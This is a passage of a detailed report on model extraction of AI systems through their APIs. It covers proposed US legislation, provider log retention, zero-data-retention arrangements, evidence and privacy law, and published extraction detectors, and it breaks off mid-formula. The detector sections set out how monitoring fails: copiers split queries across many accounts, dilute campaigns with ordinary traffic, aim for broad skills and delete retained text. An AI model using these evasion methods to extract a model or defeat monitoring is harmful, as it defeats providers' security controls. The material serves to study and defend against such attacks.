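The most developed bill on the subject is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), which Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House on 15 April 2026. As introduced, it defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The extraction must also involve getting around access controls, using false or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms that specifically prohibit training on the model's outputs. The definition excludes training that the provider's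 terms allow. Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern and timing.

This definition avoids the copyright problem because a company counts as a model's owner if intellectual property rights, contractual rights or both let it control access. A government could therefore still base a sanction on a training ban that a court might refuse to enforce.

The State Department would publish a list of attackers. A committee of agencies would decide whether to place them on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them, and the president could freeze their assets in the United States. These are government measures that apply only to foreign persons, so they would not cover an American bookkeeping firm. In the bill as introduced, "entities of concern" include any foreign person that carries out an extraction attack, wherever it is based,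 so a French bookkeeping firm with an honest account could face sanctions for training on answers in breach of its contract.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, generally supports the bill but considers the definition too broad because it relies heavily on terms of service. Providers write those terms and can usually change them, so the bill would let a private company help decide what the government may punish. The center also believes that existing laws, including the CFAA and the Defend Trade Secrets Act, are probably inadequate against large state-backed campaigns.

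The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 43–0, according to The Lobby (2026), a site that tracks legislation. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. A separate bipartisan bill would have NIST write guidance on distillation attacks, according to an October report, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

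## What inference logs record, how long they are kept and who holds them

A provider that sues a customer over extraction relies mainly on the inference log. Providers may keep the log's billing records for years, but they usually delete the text of prompts and answers within a month. Under some arrangements that AI companies introduced in 2026, only the customer keeps the text, even if that customer is suspected of extraction.

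### The fields in a log record

For each request from the bookkeeping firm, the provider can record the following.

| Field | What it can show later | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account and API key | Which customer the provider billed, and which of the customer's keys the request used | Says nothing about who was using the key |
| End-user identifier | Whether one user or thousands asked the questions | The deployer supplies it |
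| Time | The order and pace of requests, such as a steady run through the night | Honest automated jobs also run at night |
| Network address | Which server or proxy connected | Usually the deployer's own server, whoever asked the question |
| Model version | Which model gave the answers, and when | Many honest customers used the same version |
| Settings | Requests for token probabilities or a fixed answer format | Honest developers use them too |
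| Full prompt | The subjects covered, invented questions, attempts to expose hidden reasoning | Rarely reveals the purpose of a single question |
| Full answer | The exact text that could have become training data | Does not show that anyone trained on it |
| Token counts | How much material the customer collected and what it cost | Reveals nothing about the subject |

The end-user identifier is a code that the deployer can send with each request. It could show whether one bookkeeper asked 40,000 questions or 4,000 bookkeepers asked ten each, which would help a deployer prove that one of its users did the harvesting. But a deployer that makes up questions can also attach identifiers for users who don't exist.

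Recording the model version and date of each query can help rule out a suspicion of extraction. In the disagreement over Kimi K3, for example, these records could show whether Moonshot's accounts had queried Claude Fable 5 early enough to influence Kimi K3.

Token counts can help to identify a collection of answers even though they don't record the text. If investigators obtain a suspected training set, they can count the tokens in each exchange and compare the counts with the log. A single match could easily be a coincidence, but thousands in the same order would be very hard to explain as chance.

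OpenAI distinguishes customer content from "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics, billing information and the schema for structured output (a template that the customer sets for the model's answers). Zero data retention removes only customer content from the abuse-monitoring logs. A customer that made the model fill in a template with fields for "question", "reasoning" and "final answer" may therefore leave a trace of that template even if OpenAI keeps no customer content.

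### Four levels of detail

A provider that doesn't want to store its customers' text can store something derived from it, such as a hash or an embedding. A hash is a short fingerprint that a mathematical function calculates from a text. The same text gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. An embedding is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that a model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

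| What the provider keeps | What an investigator can still do | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Measure volume, pace and cost, and link accounts that share an address or payment method | The subject of every question |
| Metadata and hashes | Confirm that a text obtained elsewhere matches a logged one exactly | Reworded copies, and any text that nobody else has kept |
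| Metadata and embeddings | Find groups of similar questions and see how widely they range | The exact wording, and so any direct comparison with a training set |
| Full text | Read everything, and repeat the analysis with better methods later | Nothing that passed through the API |

Suppose the provider finds a rival's training set and wants to know whether the laptop answer in it came from the bookkeeping firm's account. With hashes, the provider can check instantly if the rival didn't edit the answer. Embeddings would show only that the firm had asked something similar, as many honest customers have. An embedding also depends on the model that produced it, so the provider has to keep that model to make new comparisons.

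Neither hashing a prompt nor converting it to an embedding makes the text anonymous. Someone who suspects that a prompt was "Can my client deduct 70 per cent of a laptop?" can hash that sentence and look for a match. Providers can prevent such guessing by including a secret key in the hash calculation. Software can sometimes reconstruct a short text from its embedding, so stored embeddings need nearly as much protection as the text itself.

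As a compromise, a provider could keep the full text of a random one per cent of requests. A campaign of a million exchanges would then leave about 10,000 to read, which is plenty to show what the customer was asking about. But if a particular answer turned up in a rival's training set, there would be only a one per cent chance that the sample contained it.

### The cost of storing a month of text

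Storage is cheap enough that it doesn't explain why providers delete text so soon. Take a provider that handles ten million requests a day and keeps each for 30 days, which makes 300 million records. If a request has 1,000 prompt tokens and 4,000 answer tokens, as in the earlier cost example, and each token takes about 4 bytes, the text occupies

10,000,000 × 30 × 5,000 × 4 bytes = 6 terabytes.

Metadata at 500 bytes a record would take 150 gigabytes, and two 32-byte hashes per request would add 19. Two embeddings per request, each a list of 1,024 four-byte numbers, would take 8,192 bytes, or about 2.5 terabytes across all requests. Ordinary compression might shrink the text to a third of its size, or 2 terabytes, so the embeddings could take more space than the compressed text they replace.

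At an assumed price of 25 dollars per terabyte per month, storing 6 terabytes costs 150 dollars a month. The same requests would bring in 12.6 million dollars over the 30 days at the token prices assumed earlier. Long software tasks need more storage because each step usually resends much of the conversation so far. At 100,000 tokens a request, the text would fill 120 terabytes and cost 3,000 dollars a month to store. Backup copies and a search index could multiply these costs several times, but they would still be small for a business with that much revenue.

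Providers have other reasons to delete logs. Customers send confidential material, privacy law limits how long providers may keep personal data, and a store of every customer's prompts is attractive to thieves and to lawyers in unrelated lawsuits.

### Hash chains and what they prove

The provider writes its own log, so a customer accused of extraction can claim that the provider edited it. A hash chain makes later editing detectable. The provider calculates the hash of each record from the record itself *and* the previous hash:

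*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ*₋₁, *rₙ*),

where *rₙ* is the new record and *H* the hash function.

In a toy version, each record is the number of tokens in an answer. The starting hash is zero. Each new hash is found by multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the new record and keeping the last three digits.

| Request | Tokens in the answer | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 31 × 0 + 120 = 120 | 120 |
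| 2 | 85 | 31 × 120 + 85 = 3,805 | 805 |
| 3 | 240 | 31 × 805 + 240 = 25,195 | 195 |

Suppose an employee later changes the second answer from 85 tokens to 850 to make the customer's collection look bigger. The second hash becomes 570 and the third 910. Anyone who had written down the original final hash, 195, would know something had changed. With this toy function, a forger could easily find different records that also give a final hash of 195. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with them.

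The chain can't reveal tampering if the provider keeps the only copy, because whoever alters a record can recalculate every hash after it. Someone outside the provider's control, such as an auditor, a timestamping service or the customer, has to hold a copy of the latest hash. If the provider sends out one hash each midnight, an employee could rewrite the current day's records undetected before then, but not those from earlier days.

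Even a properly anchored chain shows only that the records have not changed since the provider sent out the hash. It does not show whether the records were accurate when logged, whether the software logged every request, or who used the API key. Whether a court would accept such a log is a separate question of evidence law.

A provider can delete the text of an answer after 30 days and still verify its hash chain if each record in the chain contains a hash of the answer instead of the answer itself. If the answer later turns up in the customer's files, the provider can hash it and show that it matches the original record.

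The "tamper-proof log" mentioned in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* records each time an Anthropic reviewer opens a customer's retained text. It protects customers from Anthropic's staff, but it doesn't show that the record of the customer's own requests is intact.

### Standard retention periods

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days unless a service, a contract, its usage policy or the law requires otherwise. If its safety classifiers flag an exchange as a breach of the usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. That policy bans distillation, so text that the classifiers flag as extraction could still be available for a lawsuit. But a classifier is unlikely to flag a bookkeeper's question about a laptop, even if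 a customer later uses the answer to train a rival model.

OpenAI's 30-day limit applies to abuse-monitoring logs. The company also stores text that certain features need to work, which it calls application state. Uploaded files and stored conversations generally remain until the customer deletes them. So does data from the batch service, which processes many requests as one job and would suit anyone collecting answers in bulk. Batch jobs are not eligible for zero data retention. If a copier used the service and didn't delete the data, its prompts and answers could remain on OpenAI's servers long after the monitoring logs were deleted.

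Anthropic's zero data retention agreements have similar gaps. Even under these agreements, the company keeps files that a customer uploads through its Files API until the customer deletes them.

According to Anthropic, when customers use its models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company holds the retained text, even for Anthropic's most capable models. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee's reply on the company's question forum, describes the same separation for OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and OpenAI could not see them. If the bookkeeping firm bought its answers this way, the company whose model it copied would have to get the evidence from a business partner, and would have less than a month to ask for it.

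### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

Anthropic withdrew zero data retention, which many businesses had become used to, for its strongest models. From 9 June 2026, it required 30 days' retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models that it designates as "Covered Models", meaning models capable enough to pose an elevated risk if misused. The rule applies on every platform that offers them. Anthropic hoped to use the retained text to catch misuse, including repeated small variations on a forbidden prompt and state espionage campaigns. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that the policy would be unpopular and might hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

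On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. The customer either keeps the text on its own infrastructure or lets OpenAI store it, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Automated systems scan the text, and if they detect misuse, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the text, for instance to appeal against a suspension. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, *The Wall Street Journal* interpreted the announcement as an attempt to win over Anthropic's dissatisfied customers.

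Anthropic responded on 1 September with a similar design, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Businesses can store their prompts and answers in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of that traffic and send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic said it had consulted more than 100 customers, including large banks that tightly restrict who may see certain records. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

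Some reports treated this as the end of the 30-day rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described it as a reversal after pressure from businesses. The article's text is more qualified than its headline. It says the new system "will eventually" provide the privacy of zero retention and that only eligible customers would have it in the meantime.

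The rule was still in place in November. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a support page that lists models designated as late as 9 November, sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and their predecessors. It describes zero retention as a temporary option for Fable models, which Anthropic may change or withdraw, and limits it to eligible customers' "own internal business applications". A bank whose analysts use Claude might qualify. The bookkeeping firm, which sells its assistant to other businesses, would need separate terms with Anthropic to offer zero retention to its customers. The exception is therefore least available to the deployers that handle the most traffic from other people and have the best source of training material.

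Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta later that month. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that each warning is a "Safety Case" with no prompts or answers in it. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy of the text after transferring it to the customer's storage. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment.

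### Evidence in the suspect's hands

These designs make sense when the customer is a potential victim. A bank whose API key is stolen wants to know about the theft and has a strong reason to preserve the evidence. The published examples of what the monitoring should catch are mostly of this kind, or concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI agents that exceed their instructions. Neither company's announcement mentions extraction.

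Under the same design, a customer that is copying the model learns that it has attracted attention and keeps possession of the text. The Stack, a technology news site, notes that customers of the new Anthropic system store the data under their own retention policies. A copier could choose a short retention period and delete everything as soon as it was no longer needed for monitoring.

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | What the provider has without the customer's help |
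|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API account | The provider, usually for up to 30 days | The text for that period, flagged text for longer, and metadata |
| Zero data retention | The deployer, if it chose to save it | Metadata |
| Anthropic's default for Covered Models | Anthropic or a cloud company, for at least 30 days | The text for that period if the customer bought directly from Anthropic, and metadata |
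| Private Safety Processing, customer's storage | The customer | An alert's category and severity, and metadata |
| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's storage | OpenAI, encrypted with the customer's keys | The same, plus text that its staff cannot open |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customer's storage | The customer | Metadata |

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, draws the same contrast in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report. He says Anthropic originally wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wants to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer. He adds that OpenAI's system is not a forensic record and that zero retention leaves the customer to investigate. That is reasonable when a bank is investigating its own employees, but a customer suspected of copying a model has no reason to investigate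 itself.

Under what it calls Safety Retention, OpenAI may deny a particular customer zero data retention on a model if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep exchanges that its classifiers flag as possible breaches of its policies or of the customer's agreement, and its staff may read them. To use this power against a customer who is copying its model, OpenAI would have to argue that extraction counts as a severe risk. It must also notify the customer in writing beforehand, which would give them time to stop.

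A contract could improve the evidence without giving the provider the text. It could require the customer to keep monitoring data unaltered for a year, while the provider kept a chained hash of everything it wrote to the customer's storage. The provider could then use the hashes to detect an altered or missing record. It could not recover a deleted record from them, but the deletion would clearly breach the contract. Alternatively, an independent custodian could hold the encrypted text and release it only on a court's order, which would prevent the provider from reading it out of curiosity and a dishonest customer from tampering with it.

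### Extraction in March, a rival model in September

Suppose the bookkeeping firm has an ordinary account, for which the provider deletes text after 30 days. From 1 January to 31 March the firm sends 10,000 invented questions a day, a total of 900,000, to fill the gaps in its collection. It then stops and trains a student model. The provider suspects nothing until the firm releases the model on 15 September.

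| Date | Event | Extraction text that the provider still holds |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | The first day's text reaches its limit | 30 days, about 300,000 exchanges |
| 31 March | The extraction ends | The last 30 days, about 300,000 exchanges |
| 15 April | The firm is preparing its training data | The last 15 days, about 150,000 exchanges |
| 30 April | The last text reaches its limit | None |
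| 15 September | The rival model appears | None |

The provider would have needed to keep text for 168 days to still have the final day's in September, and for 257 days to have the whole campaign's. A 30-day log works for detecting copying while it is happening, but this case depends on a product that appears more than five months after the last query.

If the provider stored metadata for longer, it would still have 900,000 records in September. They could show that the firm's traffic rose sharply in January and fell in April, which model answered and how many tokens the firm received, but not whether the firm had asked about tax or whether real bookkeepers had written the questions. The provider might also still have any exchanges that a classifier had flagged, which Anthropic can keep for up to two years.

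The firm almost certainly has the text, because it needed the answers for training, unless it deleted them afterwards. It would usually have been free to do that before it expected a dispute. If the firm kept the answers and the provider kept hashes, the two could be matched.

If a provider had become suspicious earlier, on 15 March, and stopped deleting that account's logs, it would have kept everything from 14 February onwards, about half the campaign. With zero data retention, it could have saved only what arrived after the customer's arrangement changed.

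### Litigation holds

A litigation hold is an instruction to stop deleting material that may matter in a lawsuit. In American federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably expects litigation, which can be well before anyone files a claim. Retention policies usually allow for this, and both Anthropic and OpenAI make exceptions to their 30-day limits when they are legally obliged to keep data longer.

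The duty to preserve evidence applies to the provider as well as the customer. If a provider plans in March to sue the bookkeeping firm, then lets its system delete the text in April, it may have destroyed evidence the firm needed to show that its questions were innocent. The provider would have done nothing wrong by following its ordinary deletion schedule if it had no suspicion in April.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when electronic evidence is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, a court can order measures to cure that harm. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can also presume that the missing material was unfavourable, or decide the case against that party. A deployer that erased its saved answers after receiving a preservation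 letter from the provider's lawyers would risk these penalties, so its copies are safer after such a letter than before. During the lawsuit, the provider can also request the deployer's copies, including files in a cloud account the deployer controls.

### The preservation order in the New York Times case

A court can also order a company to keep text that it would normally delete. In the best-known example, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve the answers its models produced, as part of a copyright suit by *The New York Times* and other publishers. OpenAI called the demand sweeping and unnecessary in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), and appealed the order.

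The order covered consumer ChatGPT conversations and ordinary API traffic, including chats that users had deleted. It didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, which the court had excluded at a hearing on 27 May, or to ChatGPT Edu. API customers with zero data retention were also exempt; OpenAI said it stored none of their prompts or answers, so it had nothing to preserve. OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The company continued to hold some data from April to September of that year, but said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

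For a few months, then, OpenAI had to preserve the API traffic of thousands of unrelated businesses because of a lawsuit about news articles. If one of them was extracting a model in July 2025, the evidence may still exist. OpenAI could not simply search it, though, because it says it keeps the data separate from its other systems and uses it only to meet legal obligations. A provider that wanted to use such data in an extraction claim would probably need the court's permission. Because a court can override a provider's promise to delete stored text, even customers who trust their provider have a practical reason to ask for zero data retention, under which the text is never stored.

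### Limits under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when prompts or answers contain personal data, such as the names and incomes of a bookkeeper's clients. It requires a company to have a specific purpose and a lawful basis for keeping personal data, to collect no more than that purpose needs, and to delete or anonymise the data when the purpose no longer requires it. It sets no maximum number of days, and it does not protect trade information as such. The Next Web's description of retention by the provider as "awkward to sign off" under the regulation is therefore more accurate than Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates it.

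Normally the deployer is the *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data, and the provider is a *processor*, which follows the controller's instructions. But a provider that keeps the text to check whether the deployer is copying its model does so for its own purpose, so it may become a controller for that activity and need its own lawful basis. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires the provider to weigh its interest in protecting the model against the interests of the people named in the text.

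Keeping thirty days of text to catch misuse is easier to justify on that basis than keeping five years of every customer's prompts in case a rival model appears. A provider could argue more convincingly for keeping text only from accounts already under suspicion, and metadata or hashes from the rest. The regulation can still cover metadata and hashes, because a code that points to an individual can be personal data. But in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. A provider that receives only codes it can't link to end users might rely on that ruling for its metadata, but could hardly do so for prompts full of clients' names.

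People can ask a company to erase their personal data, but this right doesn't apply where the company needs the data to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. One of the bookkeeper's clients therefore couldn't force the provider to delete an exchange that the provider needed for a lawsuit against the firm. The exception covers particular claims, and would be a weak justification for keeping everything indefinitely in case a claim arises.

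### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some logs to be kept for at least six months. Under that rule, logs from the last two weeks of the March extraction would still have existed on 15 September. But the rule covers *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and an ordinary bookkeeping assistant probably isn't one.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events for safety, so that people can identify risks and substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works in use. The Act does not list the fields to record for most systems, but for remote biometric identification the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. A log could meet these requirements without containing the full text of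 every answer or anything else that helps to detect extraction.

The company whose model was copied would also usually not hold the logs that the Act requires. A software firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model and sells it under its own name is the "provider" of that high-risk system, and an employer that uses the tool is its "deployer". Each must keep the logs it controls. The company that runs the underlying language model has separate duties, including adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, but the Act doesn't require it to log every API request or set a period for keeping the text. If the recruitment firm were copying the model, the Act would require that firm to keep a log but give the model company no right of its own to see it.

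## Finding extraction in the logs

A single request rarely reveals copying, so a provider that wants to know whether somebody is harvesting answers about tax, for example, has to look for patterns across hundreds or thousands of requests. Most published detectors do this in much the same way.

1. An encoder, which is a small language model, turns each question into an embedding. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the embedding is a single number, from 0 for a question that has nothing to do with tax to 1 for a question purely about tax. The laptop question scores 0.9.
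2. The provider averages the scores for one account, or for a group of accounts, over a window such as a week. This week's average is 0.5.
3. It compares this average with past windows of ordinary traffic. In 200 such windows, the average was usually close to 0.3.
4. It sets a threshold. If it accepts false alarms in 1 per cent of ordinary windows, it picks a value that only two of the 200 exceeded, say 0.42. This week's average is above that, so the window raises an alarm.
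5. A reviewer receives a short list of the accounts that contributed most to the alarm and looks for an innocent explanation.

A provider that deletes text after 30 days can still make the comparison with older windows if it has kept their averages.

### PRADA and the watching of single accounts

Early detectors examined one customer at a time. The best known comes from *PRADA* (2018), in which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues tried to protect image classifiers. Their detector measures the distance from each new image a customer sends to the nearest of that customer's earlier images that the model put in the same class. They expected an honest customer's distances to form roughly a bell curve. Copying methods at the time made new images by altering old ones in fixed steps, so the same distances kept recurring.

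Once it has more than 100 distances, the detector removes outliers and calculates a standard measure of how closely the rest fit a bell curve, the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

*W* = (Σ *aᵢ* *x*₍*ᵢ*₎)² / Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)².

Here *x*₍*ᵢ*₎ are the distances in ascending order, *x̄* is their mean and *aᵢ* are constants derived from the normal distribution. A value near 1 means a good fit, and the detector raises an alarm when *W* falls below a threshold.

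On a model that recognises handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 caught two copying methods after 120 and 130 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a model that recognises traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of the four methods. Raising it to 0.94 caught all four, with false alarms in 0.1 per cent of cases. That rate excludes one legitimate use, in which a car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. These pictures are similar to one another, much like a copier's, and they set off many false alarms.

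Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that a copier could defeat the detector by splitting its queries among enough customer accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 split more than 16 million exchanges among about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 each. Closing accounts one by one did little to stop them. Anthropic said that "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

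PRADA also depends on copiers using artificial inputs. According to *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on a later defence, PRADA can't reliably detect methods such as KnockoffNets, which sends natural images. It doesn't work well on text either. When Liu, Guo and Dong applied the original method to text queries in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, it flagged 51.6 per cent of honest users and 49.0 per cent of copiers, which is no better than chance.

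### Comparing a window of traffic with past traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector ignores the order of queries and the distances between neighbours. It takes a window of 1,500 queries, from one account or from many, and compares the whole collection with past traffic. The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In simplified form, its square is

(average similarity within the new window) + (average similarity within past traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

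If both collections come from the same source, all three averages are about equal, say 0.4, and the result is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. If the new queries instead resemble each other more (0.6) and past traffic less (0.3), the result is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.4. The detector averages this score over 20 samples of past traffic. It needs no examples of extraction, because it sets its threshold by comparing samples of past traffic with each other 1,000 times and taking the value that 95 per cent of the results fall below.

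The researchers tested 14 pairings of copiers' queries with ordinary ones, drawn from four published extraction methods. The copiers' queries included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The ordinary queries came from sources such as film reviews, news articles and real chat. Only 0.3 per cent of the windows of ordinary queries caused a false alarm.

| Share of the window that came from the copier | Windows detected |
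|---|---|
| 5 per cent (75 queries) | 59.0 per cent |
| 10 per cent (150 queries) | 93.7 per cent |
| 25 per cent or more | 100 per cent |

The detector needed large windows. In a separate test on five of the pairings, it caught 74.4 per cent of windows with a 5 per cent share when each window held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2 per cent when each held 100. Another method, based on how far each query lies from the average, found more of these diluted campaigns in the main test (70.5 per cent), but it also flagged 14.2 per cent of ordinary windows.

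These results probably overstate how well the detector would work on a real API. For each pairing, the past traffic and the ordinary test windows came from the same dataset, so ordinary traffic never changed between calibration and testing, as real traffic does every week. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested the method on weekly chat records with a target of 1 per cent false alarms. The method flagged 11.6 per cent of the weeks that contained no campaign and caught 60 per cent of the simplest campaigns.

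An alarm from this detector also covers a whole window. If the window combines many customers, somebody still has to work out which of them caused the alarm.

### Looking for accounts that move together

Khilar, an independent researcher, studied what a provider can learn when a copier spreads a campaign over many accounts that can be linked only by their queries. Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and treated each network address as an account. Khilar developed a monitor on about one million user messages from 56 weeks, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks that had not been used to design it.

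Khilar simulated a campaign by replacing 50 ordinary accounts with 50 "colluders" working for the same copier. Each colluder sent about 33 queries a week, which was typical for an honest account, and together they sent about 1,640. In the simplest campaign, the queries were problems from a public mathematics dataset.

The monitor begins by summarising each account's queries. For a query *x* with embedding φ(*x*), it calculates

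ρ(ω) = Σ *e*^(−*i* ω·φ(*x*)),

where ω is one of several hundred randomly chosen frequencies and the sum covers all the account's queries. Each term is like an arrow of length 1 whose direction depends on the subject of the query. If all 33 queries are about nearly the same thing, the arrows line up and their sum has a length close to 33. If the subjects vary widely, the arrows partly cancel and the length is typically about √33, or 6. The monitor then subtracts what the previous four weeks of ordinary traffic would predict, so that an account doesn't stand out merely for asking about a popular subject.

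The next step compares every account with every other to find a group that deviates in the same direction. A simple version of this comparison can easily pick out a single unusual account instead. Suppose a chemistry student deviates from ordinary traffic by 9 units in one direction, and three colluders each deviate by 2 units in another. The comparison adds up the squares of these deviations, so the monitor would pick the student, who scores 9² = 81, over the colluders, who together score 3 × 2² = 12.

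Khilar's remedy, called hollowing, removes each account's comparison with itself and scales all accounts to the same length. The student's score drops to 0 because the student resembles nobody else, while the colluders score 2 as a group because each still matches two others. If ordinary questions diluted the campaign and halved the colluders' deviations, their score in the simple version would fall from 12 to 3, but their hollowed score would stay at 2.

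Finally, the monitor scores the group it has found:

*T* = log *S*(broad) − log *S*(fine).

*S* measures how concentrated the group's queries are compared with independent queries, first by general subject and then by near-duplicates. A company's scripts often send almost identical prompts, which raises both values and keeps *T* low. A group that concentrates on one subject without sending near-duplicates gets a high *T*.

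The threshold comes from the scores of whole past weeks. Khilar warns against the common shortcut of shuffling past queries or accounts to simulate ordinary traffic, because honest users also send similar queries at the same time. A homework deadline, for example, can send hundreds of students to the same problems. Shuffling breaks up these groups, so the threshold is too low and the monitor raises too many false alarms.

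### Results on 17 untouched weeks

The table shows the share of weeks in which each of three versions of the monitor raised an alarm. The basic version has no hollowing, and the multi-group version scores up to 20 hollowed groups and keeps the highest score.

| Traffic added to the week | Basic | Hollowed | Multi-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics campaign over 50 accounts | 86% | 100% | 97% |
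| The same campaign diluted with ordinary questions | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' questions, with more mathematics than usual | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Honest benchmark run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Honest benchmark run from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

All three versions caught the simple campaign in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks. Monitors that checked each account separately, which Khilar tried only on the development weeks, caught it in at most 1 per cent. The hollowed version also detected most diluted campaigns. Its detection rate rose from 57 to 96 per cent when it covered all the active accounts in a week. The false alarm rate was nearly twice the intended 1 per cent, and Khilar advises providers to budget for that.

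Detection depended heavily on the subject. On the development weeks, the basic version caught 93 per cent of mathematics campaigns and 62 per cent of programming campaigns, but only 1 per cent of those that used a broad set of instructions. A copier who wants a narrow skill is therefore easier to detect than one who wants a model's general abilities.

An alarm also identified only some of the colluding accounts. In the development weeks, 94 to 100 per cent of the accounts on the basic version's short list were colluders, but the list contained only about 6 to 15 of the 50 colluders (12 to 31 per cent). A provider that closed those accounts would leave most of the campaign running.

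Khilar's monitor responds to any coordinated interest in a subject that ordinary users seldom ask about. Khilar had expected it to respond to machine-generated questions, but in the development weeks it caught campaigns of human-written mathematics questions more often than machine-generated ones (94 per cent against 79). This was one of 184 predictions that Khilar wrote down before the experiments. Of these, 74 turned out wrong, and Khilar published them all with the code.

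### When colluders are rare

The good results come from small populations in which colluders were common. The weekly windows held a few hundred accounts at most, and 14 to 50 per cent of them were colluders. If 50 of a provider's 100,000 accounts are extracting, their share is 0.05 per cent.

Khilar found no version of the monitor that a provider could deploy when the colluders' share was 2.5 per cent or less, because each one either missed the campaigns or raised too many false alarms. In one experiment that combined accounts from different weeks into larger populations, the basic version's detection rate fell from 100 per cent to zero as the colluders' share fell from 20 per cent to 0.5. When Khilar specified which accounts were colluding, their score exceeded the threshold at every population size, so the evidence was still in the queries. The monitor picked the wrong group because honest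 groups stood out more.

A few accounts identified by other means are therefore very useful. Given 30 per cent of the colluders, Khilar's method recovered 96 to 100 per cent of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. The test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, and its thresholds were set using the correct answers, so the result shows what is possible under ideal conditions.

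Request times can extend a short list in a similar way, and a provider keeps them even for customers with zero data retention. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, starts from the fact that most copying programs wait for one answer before they send the next request. If eight such programs share 40 accounts, no more than about eight accounts are busy at any moment, and that number hardly changes. Among 40 unrelated users it would rise and fall freely. Khilar measures the difference with the ratio

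*R* = (variance of the number of busy accounts) / (sum of each account's own variance),

which is about 1 for independent users and below 1 for accounts that take turns.

Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the timing method ranked the rest within 20 minutes. For several types of campaign, a randomly chosen colluder ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 92 to 100 per cent of the time. The tests used a live system with 742 keys and production records with 1,611 to 3,069 accounts. But as Khilar notes, timing shows that accounts share machinery, not why they do. A company that spreads a large job over its own keys produces the same pattern.

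### Honest customers who look like copiers

The benchmark rows in the table are the most troubling for a business customer. Groups of honest accounts that worked through a published set of mathematics problems set off the basic version as often as distillation did. Broader tests caused alarms in only 2 to 7 per cent of the development weeks. A deployer that tests its product only on tax questions sends the kind of narrow, repetitive traffic that is more likely to cause false alarms. The customer who complained of a false accusation in November 2026 gave this sort of benchmarking as the explanation.

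Better engineering cannot fully solve this, because there is a mathematical limit on any test that relies on queries alone. Let α be the share of weeks without a campaign in which a test may raise a false alarm. Let π be the share of such weeks in which some honest group sends queries with exactly the same statistical pattern as the campaign's. The test can then detect the campaign in at most

α / π

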